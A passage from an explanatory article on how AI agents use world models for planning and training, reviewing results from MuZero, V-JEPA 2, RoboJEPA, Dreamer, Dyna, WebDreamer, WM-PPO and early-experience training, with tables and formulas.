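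Another result is stronger evidence that a good model is not enough. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tries every action in turn, performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. The new search relied on the value network's estimates for bad moves, which were unreliable because the network had learned from games in which the agent rarely made such moves. For the same reason, planning helped little in unfamiliar mazes. Agents improved somewhat with the perfect simulator but still scored well below agents trained on those mazes.

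These experiments cover single tasks with mostly predictable rules, where a policy gets enough training to learn good behavior. They probably understate the value of planning when the goal changes or a situation falls outside what training covered, both of which robots face constantly.

### How errors grow and planners exploit them

A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds each of the model's predictions back into the model as input for the next. If each prediction is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all of them are right in 77% of five-step plans but 36% of twenty-step plans. In practice, one wrong prediction also makes the next more likely to be wrong, just as one mistake leads to another in a cloned policy.

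Planning also tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose the booking model wrongly predicts that adding a bag to the basic fare is free. The predicted price of that plan falls to €60, so the planner picks it and the passenger pays €100. If the model had predicted too high a price, the planner would only have overlooked the plan. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model overrates. If a thousand plans are equally good, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the plan with the highest score will seem about 32 points better than it is, on average. With ten plans, the figure is about 15.

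Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured this effect in a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze. Their planner started from random actions and adjusted them in up to 90 small steps, each of which lowered the predicted distance to the goal. The researchers then reset the simulator to the same state and carried out the plans. The first 10 adjustments reduced the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 30 it was 22.8, and after 90 it had risen to 23.4. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between predicted and actual error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

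They explain this by writing the predicted cost as the actual cost minus the model's optimism. An adjustment can lower the predicted cost by improving the plan or by increasing the optimism, and the planner cannot tell these apart. Choosing between given plans is less demanding. If the model is equally optimistic about all of them, the best plan still comes first. Liu and colleagues tested this by having one unchanged model rank sets of eight plans from three sources:

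| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and actual error | Model picked the best of eight | Actual error of its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search against the model | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| A network that proposes actions for the goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

A random pick would be the best of eight 12.5% of the time, so the model ranked the heavily optimised plans no better than chance. It ranked recorded actions most accurately, but few of these led towards the goal. The network in the last row had learned from recordings which actions connect one state to another, so its proposals were realistic and relevant. When the world model only chose among 100 of these proposals, the actual error fell to 20.2, lower than the search reached at any tested length.

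This design uses something close to imitation to generate candidate actions, and consequence prediction to choose between them. MuZero is similar, since its policy steers the search towards moves whose value estimates are reliable.

### Robots that plan towards a picture

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2022 that machines should learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and should then act by searching for actions whose predicted results satisfy an objective. He later called such systems "objective-driven". He also proposed that models predict compressed representations of what they see instead of every pixel, because details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable and rarely matter for a decision.

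Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tried this on real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained a network to fill in hidden parts of more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. They then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human remote control. These recordings included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels. The second network receives the current image, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the representation of the next image. Each action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

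The system receives a picture of the goal and follows the MPC loop. It samples 800 possible actions, predicts the result of each, and refines the set ten times with the cross-entropy method. It then carries out the best action and observes the scene again. Each action takes about 16 seconds of computation.

For comparison, Assran and colleagues used Octo, a robot policy from 2024 that earlier researchers had trained on more than a million recorded robot runs. They trained it further by behaviour cloning on the whole collection of recordings from which V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours came, with pictures as goals. Neither system had seen the two laboratories where the tests took place. Each system made ten attempts per task in each laboratory:

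| Task | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planning) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner did much better on most tasks that involve an object. But the two systems differ in more than their training objective. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on a million hours of video and searches for many seconds before each action, while Octo was trained on far more robot data and acts without search. The table therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from predicting consequences.

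In a second comparison, Assran and colleagues kept the planning method the same but replaced the predictor with Cosmos, a video generator that they had trained further on robot actions. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many samples. The robot never succeeded in picking up and placing the cup with Cosmos, but it did in 80% of attempts with V-JEPA 2-AC in the same laboratory. The smaller number of samples may explain part of the difference, but a developer with a real robot faces the same limit on computing time.

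People also did some of the planning for V-JEPA 2-AC. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it pictures of the object in the gripper and near its destination, as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Assran and colleagues say the system needs the intermediate pictures because its prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially as it plans further ahead. Because it needed this help, the system was less autonomous than its success rates suggest.

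Its successor does without these pictures. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of action recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and gave them a single picture of the final state. They also report results for two policies, π0-FAST and π0.5, which take written instructions and learned from demonstrations:

| | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
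|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues include these policies as context, not as a direct comparison, because a written instruction and a picture set a goal in different ways. Still, the policies' results fit what one would expect from imitation. They did best at pick-and-place, which was the hardest of the three tasks but also the main subject of the recordings that Zholus and colleagues think influenced them. They did badly at lifting, which is rarely mentioned in those recordings. The planner's results depended more on how many steps the task required.

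Better prediction led to better planning in these experiments. Small and large RoboJEPA models used the same search, and success on the real robot generally rose with model size. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. Larger models also recovered from mistakes more reliably. In a simulated kitchen where the arm had to reach around an appliance, however, larger models at first had no consistent advantage. Zholus and colleagues had trained the models to predict only two steps from their own predictions. After the researchers extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training, performance rose steadily with the amount of computation.

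*Slot-JEPA* (2026) tests the predictor's importance more directly. Planning with V-JEPA 2.1, an improved version of the video model, succeeded in 35.2% of robot-arm tasks. Replacing only the predictor, with the same image representation and goal score, raised this to 58.3%. This gain of 23 points is good evidence that a better model of consequences can make the same planner more capable. The full system, which organises its predictions around objects, reached 86.1%.

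### Asking for the action that led to success

Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer are two methods that label each recording with its result. A network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the total reward R that followed, written p(a | s, R). To get good behaviour, developers enter a high R and have the agent take the predicted action. This is imitation with one additional input, and it needs neither search nor a model of what each action does. It works well on many standard tests, such as Atari games and simulated walking.

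It can fail badly when luck affects the result. Suppose action A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while action B always pays 5. A dataset contains 500 runs with each action. About 50 runs paid 10, and all of them used A. Someone who asks the network for a return of 10 therefore gets A:

P(A | R = 10) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

A model of consequences answers the opposite question, namely what happens after each action:

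- E[R | A] = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- E[R | B] = 5

Both calculations use the same recordings, but only the second shows that B is better. A larger dataset doesn't help the first, because every run that earned a reward of 10 will still have used A.

Requests for modest returns can fail too, although asking for 5 would select B here. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a gambling game. One action always returns 1, and another sometimes returns 1 but averages −2.5. The gamble produced a third of the recorded runs that returned 1, so a network asked for a return of 1 gambles a third of the time. Its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17.

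Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy trained this way consistently reaches a goal if and only if selecting the runs that reached it does not change how the environment appears to behave. In the first example, A pays out in 10% of all its runs but in 100% of the selected ones, so the condition fails. The mistake resembles the one in the prize and frog example, but here the selected runs make a lucky outcome look like the result of a good choice.

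Their remedy, ESPER, groups the recorded runs so that a run's group gives no information about its luck, and labels each run with the average return of its group. In the gambling game, all runs with the same action would form one group. They compared ESPER with the original method and with CQL, which learns values from recordings. The best possible score in each game is 1:

| | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
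|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

To separate luck from behaviour, ESPER trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and the action. During training, it uses this network to check that the groups contain no hidden information about chance. Predicting consequences therefore corrects the labels, but the final policy acts without predicting consequences.

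An outcome-conditioned policy repeats the actions that came before the requested outcome in its data. It looks goal-directed because its actions change with the request, but it can't check whether an action would bring about that outcome again. The proposal network in CriticJEPA learns in a similar way, from pairs of actions and the states they reached. However, the world model does this check on the proposed actions before the robot moves.

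### Language agents that simulate first

Web agents have a particular reason to plan in a model. They often cannot undo an action on a live website to try another, so searching over real pages may be slow or impossible. WebDreamer, the method of *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), uses a language model to simulate the page that each possible action would produce, then chooses an action based on these simulations. On three benchmarks, it did substantially better than agents that act without simulation. It was also competitive with search over real pages and four to five times more efficient. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.1 million synthetic web interactions simulated about as well as the much larger GPT-4o.

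Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how accurate such simulations are in five text environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, SciWorld of science experiments and TextWorld of text adventures. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and StableToolBench contains the responses of software tools. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The researchers also let agents complete whole tasks inside the simulation and then replayed their actions in the real environment. The last column divides the success rate of these replays by the agents' usual success rate:

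| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict | Replay ratio, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | – |

Exact matching is a strict test, especially in TextWorld, where different sentences can describe the same situation. Even so, a small, specially trained model was far more accurate than one of the strongest general models of 2025.

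The simulation was least reliable in the shop, because the model had to invent the search results. Starting it from real search results raised the replay ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1. Accuracy also depended on whose behaviour the model had learned from. In SciWorld, a model trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a replay ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same amount of data from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. A model trained only on a competent agent's actions is worse at predicting the results of unusual actions, which are often the ones a weaker agent needs to check.

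Li and colleagues then used the simulation to check purchases in WebShop, where a purchase ends the task and a wrong one can't be corrected. Before each purchase, the agent simulated the result and went ahead only if the simulation predicted success. With at most four checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9%, GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-5 and Claude lost most of this gain. Li and colleagues think that repeated checks lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. The gain may also shrink because an agent that proposes many purchases is more likely to find a wrong one that the simulation wrongly predicts will succeed.

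In that experiment, the researchers decided when the agent had to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agents decide. They tested nine vision-language models on four interactive tasks, including Sokoban and navigation through a house. Each agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real, so the predictions were always correct.

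Most of the models nevertheless did slightly worse on average with the simulator than without it. The exceptions were from the GPT-5 family. Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and within the GPT series the larger models used it less than the smaller ones. When agents did simulate, they often tried only one possible action, or ignored the result in favour of their own reasoning. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is deciding when to simulate, what a predicted result means and how to act on it. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle this better. But a language agent has to learn to compare predicted outcomes, a step that the designers of MPC wrote into its loop.

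## Learning to act from imagined outcomes

A planner has to run its world model before every action, which took V-JEPA 2-AC about 16 seconds per action. Developers can avoid this delay by using the world model during training to simulate the results of a policy's actions. The trained policy then acts without the model, as quickly as a cloned policy does.

### Sutton's Dyna

Sutton proposed this scheme in 1990, in a family of systems called Dyna. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a loop that mixes real and hypothetical steps:

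1. Decide whether the next step will be real or hypothetical.
2. Start from the current state if the step is real, or pick any state if it is hypothetical.
3. Choose an action, and get the next state and the reward from the world or from the learned model.
4. If the step was real, update the model with what happened.
5. Update the value estimates and the policy in the same way in both cases.

One version, Dyna-Q, stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the value of taking that action there. After each step it applies the rule

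Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and β sets the size of the change. The model therefore has to supply a reward as well as a next state.

Suppose the booking agent passes through a search form, a fare page and a payment page, and gets a reward of 1 for booking a ticket. All its estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The first real booking raises the estimate for "Pay now" to 1. The earlier estimates stay at 0 because the payment page still had a value of 0 when the agent reached it. Without a model, the agent needs a second booking to raise the fare page's estimate to 0.9 and a third to raise the search form's to 0.81. A model lets it make both updates right after the first booking by replaying the two earlier clicks.

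Sutton tested Dyna in a maze of 54 squares with a reward only at the goal. With 100 hypothetical steps per real step, it usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, a version without hypothetical steps had learned only the last move before the goal.

He then changed the maze during training. When he blocked a short path and opened a longer one, Dyna-Q found the new route after about 800 steps. When he opened a shortcut and left the old route intact, only a version with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found the shortcut. The other systems' models still had a wall there, because a learned model is corrected only in places the policy visits, and their policies kept to the old route.

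*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton's short summary of the idea, adds that the agent does no planning between perceiving and acting. Dyna had every part of the agent Sutton favours today except the perception component.

### Dreamer's three networks

Sutton's maze was small enough for a table that listed every state. Dreamer, a series of agents led by Danijar Hafner, uses neural networks instead and can learn from images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, which trains three networks together:

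- The world model compresses each observation into a compact code. Given an action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues.
- The critic predicts the total future reward from a state.
- The actor, which is Dreamer's name for the policy, chooses actions.

The actor plays in the real environment, and the world model learns from the recordings. The actor then practises in the world model, starting from a recorded state. It picks an action, the world model returns the next code and a predicted reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. Researchers call this training in imagination. The critic learns from the predicted rewards and its own estimate of the rewards that would follow the last step. This estimate lets the actor account for rewards far beyond the 16 steps. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 230 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate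 one.

Apart from a scaling factor and a bonus for varied behaviour, the actor minimises

−Σ (Rₜ − v(sₜ)) log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Rₜ is the return in the imagined rollout and v(sₜ) is what the critic expected. This closely resembles the imitation loss. Imitation gives every action of the expert the same weight. Dreamer uses its own imagined actions and weights each one by how much better it turned out than expected. If the critic expected 0.4 and the rollout returned 0.7, the action gets a weight of 0.3 and becomes more likely. If the rollout returned 0.1, the weight is −0.3 and the action becomes less likely.

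The reward comes from the world model's reward predictor, which learns from real rewards. Without this predictor, there would be no returns to weight the actions by.

When Dreamer acts in the actual environment, it samples actions from the actor without looking ahead. With a single configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

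### Cloning and imagination on the same recordings

The third Dreamer learned without demonstrations, so we can learn little from its results about how imagined practice compares with imitation. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) compares the two much more directly, using Dreamer 4, an agent that learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft and never interacted with the game during training. To get a diamond, a player has to make wooden, stone and iron tools in turn. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

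Dreamer 4's training has three phases:

1. A network learns to predict the video from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learns to copy the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict rewards. The rewards come from event logs in the recordings, which show when a player completed a task.
3. The policy practises on imagined rollouts to earn more predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the cloned policy.

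Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against overly optimistic predictions. In the second phase, the network learns to copy from recordings that accomplish a task, but it learns to predict from an unfiltered sample. Otherwise it would predict success too often, much like the policies in the gambling game that treated luck as skill. They also prevented the task from directly influencing the predicted video, because a model given the task "mine a diamond" might otherwise predict diamonds whatever the agent did.

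They compared the full agent with three cloned policies. One learned from scratch, one started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one was Dreamer 4 itself before the third phase. Each played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes in the real game:

| Milestone | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning on world-model features | Training in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
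| Iron ore | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Learning to predict the video before cloning raised success at the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. It helped more than the general knowledge in Gemma 3, which was trained with far more data and computation. The comparison with cloning from scratch is not quite equal, because the policy cloned from scratch saw only the recordings relevant to the tasks, while the world model learned from all of them.

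Practice in imagination then raised success from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to a successful pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. This comparison is cleaner because both agents have the same network and recordings, and the third phase changes only the small output layers that choose actions and estimate values. However, the third phase also uses predicted rewards to improve the policy, which cloning does not, so the 12-point gain reflects prediction and reward together. Practice hardly changed the early milestones, where the clone already succeeded almost every time, and the agent obtained diamonds in only 7 of the 1,000 episodes.

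To test the world model separately, the researchers had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, Oasis. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis often added large structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's model still bases its predictions on only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and the items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

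The model needed few recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% of the accuracy gain it got from the full set of actions, by one standard measure of image quality. Most video on the internet has no record of actions, so needing few of them would matter a lot for training on it.

### Successors in 2026

Dreamer 4's diamond rate is no longer close to the best AI result in Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes language-model agents that finished the game together. Dreamer 4 is still more useful for comparing training methods, because its agents were all trained on the same recordings.

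Newer world-model agents still combine prediction with other kinds of training. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) trains a Minecraft controller with a single objective that includes prediction, reward, value and behaviour cloning. *Embodied Graph* (2026) replaces Dreamer's world model with one based on relations. In a comparison with the third Dreamer and three other methods, only its agent found diamonds within five million training steps.

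In robotics, WMPO and GigaBrain-0.5M\* improve policies with experience that a world model generates. *Imagine-RL* (2026), which summarises this work, leaves a large robot policy unchanged and trains a small network to steer it. A world model uses camera and torque data to predict the results of each short sequence of actions, and the small network learns from the values of these predictions.

### When the imagined world is wrong

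If a model contains an error, a planner that exploits it makes a bad choice, but a policy trained in the model can learn to exploit it habitually. Researchers often call this problem model exploitation, according to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026). Dyna and the third Dreamer partly remedy it by running their policies in the real environment and training the model on any failures. Dreamer 4 cannot do this because it learns only from recordings, which is one reason to keep its policy close to the human players' behaviour.

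Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate errors in the predicted reward from errors in the predicted state. If J is a policy's return in the real environment and Ĵ its return in the model, they show that

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C · ε_dyn, where C = γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the model's largest one-step errors in predicting the reward and the next state. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much a small difference can change the next state, the reward and the policy's action. The formula applies to environments without randomness, and only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1.

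Suppose γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.5. A reward error of 0.01 per step can change the total return by at most 0.1. A state error of the same size can change it by up to 0.42 if L_f is 0.5, and by up to 2.45 if L_f is 0.7, because a higher L_f makes each error affect later states more. These are worst cases. The bound held in all 525 numerical tests, but in the median test the actual gap was about 65 times smaller than the bound.

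Random errors in the reward average out over many rollouts, but systematic errors do not. If the booking agent's reward model counts a full basket as a completed booking, more practice will make the agent better at filling baskets. Predicting the website accurately would not help, because the mistake is in how the reward model scores the predicted pages.

### Language agents that value predicted results

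A predicted text observation does not show whether the agent is closer to its goal. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with household tasks. Opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug, which the task requires, may produce only a brief confirmation.

Their method, WM-PPO, extends PPO, a standard RL algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The only reward is 1 for completing a task within 40 actions, so PPO's critic in effect estimates the probability of success from each state. Ordinary PPO applies the critic only to states the agent reaches. In WM-PPO, the policy generates four candidate actions at each step, a world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action, and the critic estimates the probability of success from each predicted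 observation.

Gao and colleagues first tested the parts separately in ALFWorld, with a partly trained policy that had four billion parameters. The policy and critic stayed fixed, and only the way of choosing an action changed:

| How the agent chose | Success |
|---|---|
| One suggestion, without comparison | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among four suggestions | 56.9% |
| Critic's value, with predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
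| Critic's value, with predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's value, with the true next observation | 70.4% |

The last three rows used the same critic, so the better choices came from better predictions. When the agent used the true results only to check whether an action would finish the task immediately, and otherwise took a majority vote, it reached 59.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the critic valued states in the middle of a task.

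The critic was unreliable when two actions were about equally good. The researchers estimated the real chances of success for 195 pairs of actions by playing the rest of each game several times. The critic ranked only 57% of the pairs correctly, but it was right in 11 of the 12 cases where one action always led to success and the other never did.

### What the model could not know

The trained world model exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects, which made up about a fifth of the total. No amount of training could make predictions about new objects certain, because the agent's history does not include the contents of a closed cabinet.

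The model could still make useful guesses. When comparing a random case where the target object was present with one where it was absent, the trained model gave the first a higher probability 81% of the time. The untrained model did so 62% of the time, and chance is 50%. Success fell from 70.4% to 59.1% when the researchers deleted newly revealed objects from the true observations, so the hidden information was important for choosing well.

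WM-PPO also uses just one prediction for each action, which hides uncertainty. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of five cabinets. Each cabinet most likely has no mug in it, so the five predictions could make opening any of them look pointless. Averaging the value over several possible results would avoid this mistake.

### Putting the comparisons into the policy

The researchers next tested whether the policy could learn from these comparisons and then act without them. The policy played 500 new games, which contained 8,042 points where its four suggestions included at least two different actions. At each point, the world model and critic selected one action. If one of the four suggestions was the selected action, it received a weight of +3/4 and each of the others received −1/4. A PPO update then made the policy more likely to choose the selected action.

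One round of training raised the policy's success rate on its own from 57.1% to 65.3%, nearly as high as when it chose actions with the help of the trained world model. Training on majority votes from the same games left the rate at 56.9%. The update didn't use task rewards directly, but the critic had learned its values from those rewards earlier.

All three models continue to learn during full training. The critic also learns to match the average value of the four predicted results. The system also tests its comparisons by returning to an earlier point in a game, taking a different action and playing on to the end. It gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that have recently matched real outcomes.

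Gao and colleagues trained agents in ALFWorld and in the harder ScienceWorld, where tasks often require preparing something before giving an answer. PPO and WM-PPO took similar numbers of real steps, and every policy acted alone in the final test:

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with about 40% more real steps | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| PPO with majority-vote labels | 17.2% | 25.0% |
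| Extra branches, but no comparison of suggestions | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Suggestions valued directly, without a world model | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| World model fixed after its initial training | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| WM-PPO without the extra target for the critic | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Full WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

The world model accounts for only part of the improvement over PPO. In ALFWorld, returning to earlier points and trying other actions, without using any predicted results, accounted for 15 of the 24 extra percentage points. In ScienceWorld, the same method accounted for less than 2 of the 14.

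The control that values suggestions directly trains a network to estimate each action's chance of success without predicting the next observation. The comparable version of WM-PPO, which lacks the extra critic target, beat this control by 4 points in ALFWorld and by about 1 in ScienceWorld, but both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from valuing actions the agent did not take, whether or not it predicts their consequences. Predictions did improve accuracy in the clearest ScienceWorld comparisons, where only one of two actions led to success. WM-PPO favoured the right action in 85% of these cases, compared with 76% for direct valuation.

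In ScienceWorld, the fixed world model became less accurate as the policy improved and reached new situations, and the agent using it did no better than ordinary PPO. This result comes from a single run. In ALFWorld, the agent with the fixed model reached 93.4% after longer training, compared with 88.7% for full WM-PPO. PPO had by then reached 85.0%, so WM-PPO's main advantage in ALFWorld was faster learning. However, WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO for a similar number of real steps.

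The trained policies also behaved differently. In tasks that required heating, cooling or cleaning an object, PPO's policy put the object away too early in 41% of the episodes where it had picked it up, compared with 17% for WM-PPO. One ScienceWorld task asks the agent to select a non-living thing and move it into a box. If the agent selects air, it can keep playing and the next observation shows no failure, but air cannot go into the box. The critics valued the predicted result of selecting air at 0.03 to 0.34, and the predicted result of going to the hallway at 0.54 to 0.80. When the researchers played on from each action, none of 24 attempts succeeded after selecting air, while 19 of 24 succeeded after going to the hallway.

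## Training the acting model to predict what its actions do

WM-PPO's policy acts alone after training, but it learns with the help of a separate world model. Developers can do without one by training the policy both to choose actions and to predict the observations that follow, with both tasks changing the same weights. On the booking site, the trained agent reads the form and clicks without simulating anything first, just as a cloned policy does. So any benefit has to come from knowledge the two tasks share, since the weights trained to predict an error message after 31 February also choose the date.

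The combined objective usually has the form

loss = L_act + λ · L_obs

Here L_act is the ordinary loss for imitation or reinforcement learning, L_obs measures how poorly the model predicted the observations that followed each action, and λ sets the weight of L_obs.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call such additions auxiliary tasks. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, gave three of them to an agent called UNREAL:

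L_UNREAL = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_Q + λ_RP L_RP

The first term is the loss of A3C, a standard RL algorithm. The other terms train the network to estimate values from stored experience, to control changes in the image, and to predict rewards. UNREAL did not predict whole observations, but its extra tasks were also meant to give the network something to learn from when rewards are rare.

A small experiment in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) suggests when learning to predict helps. The agents had to keep track of a hidden state. In simple versions of the task, even training an agent to predict the true state added almost nothing, because it had already learned to track the state from reward alone. In a harder version, the researchers gave agents an extra stream of symbols that partly revealed the state. Agents that only read the symbols earned a reward of 0.90, and agents that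 also learned to predict them earned 0.93. The gap was wider under unfamiliar conditions, with scores of 0.61 and 0.80.

### Trying the actions an expert did not take

Zhang and colleagues call their method early experience. It starts from an expert's recording with N steps. At each state sᵢ, the researchers choose K actions that differ from the expert's, carry them out, and save the states that result. The model then trains in two stages:

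1. Prediction: minimise −Σ log p_θ(sᵢʲ | sᵢ, aᵢʲ), where aᵢʲ is the j-th alternative action at state sᵢ, and sᵢʲ is the state it led to. This stage also includes the expert's own actions and their results.
2. Imitation: minimise the usual imitation loss on the expert's actions.

Both stages train the same language model, with weights θ. The model trains for one pass through the prediction data, then on imitation for the remaining steps. Imitation has to come last because prediction alone does not teach the model which action to choose.

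The expert recordings for ALFWorld's household tasks contain 21,031 steps. Adding eight other actions at each step produced 189,279 prediction examples. One task is to put two books on a bed. The expert stands at a desk with three books on it and picks one up. The alternatives include examining the desk or a drawer, both of which return "Nothing happens."

The alternatives are only loosely the agent's "own" actions. In ALFWorld, the researchers drew them at random from the list of permitted actions. In WebShop, a simulated shop, they mixed random actions with the model's proposals. Trying several actions from one state requires returning to that state each time, which live websites often don't allow.

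Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. Besides ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, these were TravelPlanner, where the agent plans trips of several days within constraints; BFCLv3, where it calls software functions; Tau-Bench, where it serves a simulated shop customer; SearchQA, where it answers questions with a search engine; and WebArena-Lite, where it navigates websites. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1:

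| | Imitation | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| BFCLv3 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| SearchQA (F1, a measure of answer overlap) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

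Training on prediction outperformed imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. The largest gain was in WebShop, where the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 41.8% to 60.2%.

Some of the best results came from tasks unlike those in the recordings. After imitation alone, the 8B model's success rate on ALFWorld dropped from 80.5% on familiar tasks to 63.3% on unfamiliar ones. With prediction training, it dropped only from 85.9% to 78.1%. One would expect this if the extra data taught the model about situations that the expert avoided. The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar BFCLv3 tasks, where prediction training improved the same model's success rate only from 6.7% to 7.6%.

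Prediction also reduced the need for expert demonstrations. In WebShop, a model trained with prediction on an eighth of the demonstrations beat one trained by imitation on all of them. In ALFWorld, half was enough. But prediction required far more interaction with the environment, so the method replaces human effort with computer time. Trying more alternative actions in each state generally led to better results.

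### Are the observed results necessary?

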